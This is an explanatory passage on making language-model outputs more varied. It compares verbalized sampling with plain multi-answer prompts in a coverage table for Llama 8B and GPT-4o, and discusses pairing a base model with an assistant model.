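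Verbalized sampling needs no access to a model's parameters, so anyone can try it on a commercial assistant. Zhang and colleagues proposed it to get around the bias toward typical answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one joke from the list at random, according to the stated probabilities. This gives less likely jokes a chance to appear, whereas five separate requests might all return the same one.

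In this method, the model describes a distribution and an ordinary random number generator samples from it. GPT-4o could describe distributions in Jang and colleagues' tests, even though it couldn't sample from them.

The probabilities may add little if a user only wants a varied list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for many answers, using questions that have several correct answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers a model gave when it was allowed up to 50.

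| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for many answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Second prompt, without probabilities | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Second prompt, with probabilities (original verbalized sampling) | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Asking for probabilities improved Llama's coverage with both prompts, but for GPT-4o it made almost no difference with one and reduced coverage with the other. The choice of prompt mattered more, with the plain request beating the original verbalized sampling prompt by about 9 points for Llama and 21 for GPT-4o. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from asking for many answers in one reply. Asking for probabilities should help more in tasks such as forecasting a survey, where the user needs the right proportions.

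Verbalized sampling makes the model write extra text, such as five jokes for a user who may read only one. The extra text is short for jokes but substantial for long stories or reports. The method also leaves the underlying narrowing in place. When Springer and colleagues had assistants write several stories at once, the stories became more varied but were still less varied than the base models'. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* found that restoring base-model layers and using verbalized sampling worked well together, which suggests the prompt alone had not brought out all the available variety.

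### Pairing a base model with an assistant

If one set of parameters can't do both jobs well enough, a system can use two. Li and colleagues propose a program that decides when to call a predictor and when to call an agent. The predictor could also simulate what might happen next to help the agent choose what to do. The user would then have both abilities even if, as Li and colleagues claim, the two kinds of model differ.

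Researchers have already tested simple ways to combine a base model with an assistant. Kang and colleagues simulated users by having a base model write replies and an assistant choose among them. Tan and colleagues used a base model to score an assistant's answers. Neither method requires retraining the language models, so the assistant is as reliable as before when used alone.

The assistant's preferences can still narrow the result if it chooses among the candidates. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 10% of its answers. Ten candidates will include at least one river about 65% of the time, so an assistant that picks a river whenever one is available would raise the river's share to about 65%. The system keeps more variety if the assistant only rejects unsuitable candidates and the program draws at random from the rest.

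A pair also needs more memory and computation than a single model, and the base model hasn't had safety training, so the assistant has to catch anything harmful the base model writes. Outsiders can't build such a pair from the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't offer the base versions. The developers could, for example by letting an assistant consult its base model's forecast of a customer's reaction before replying.
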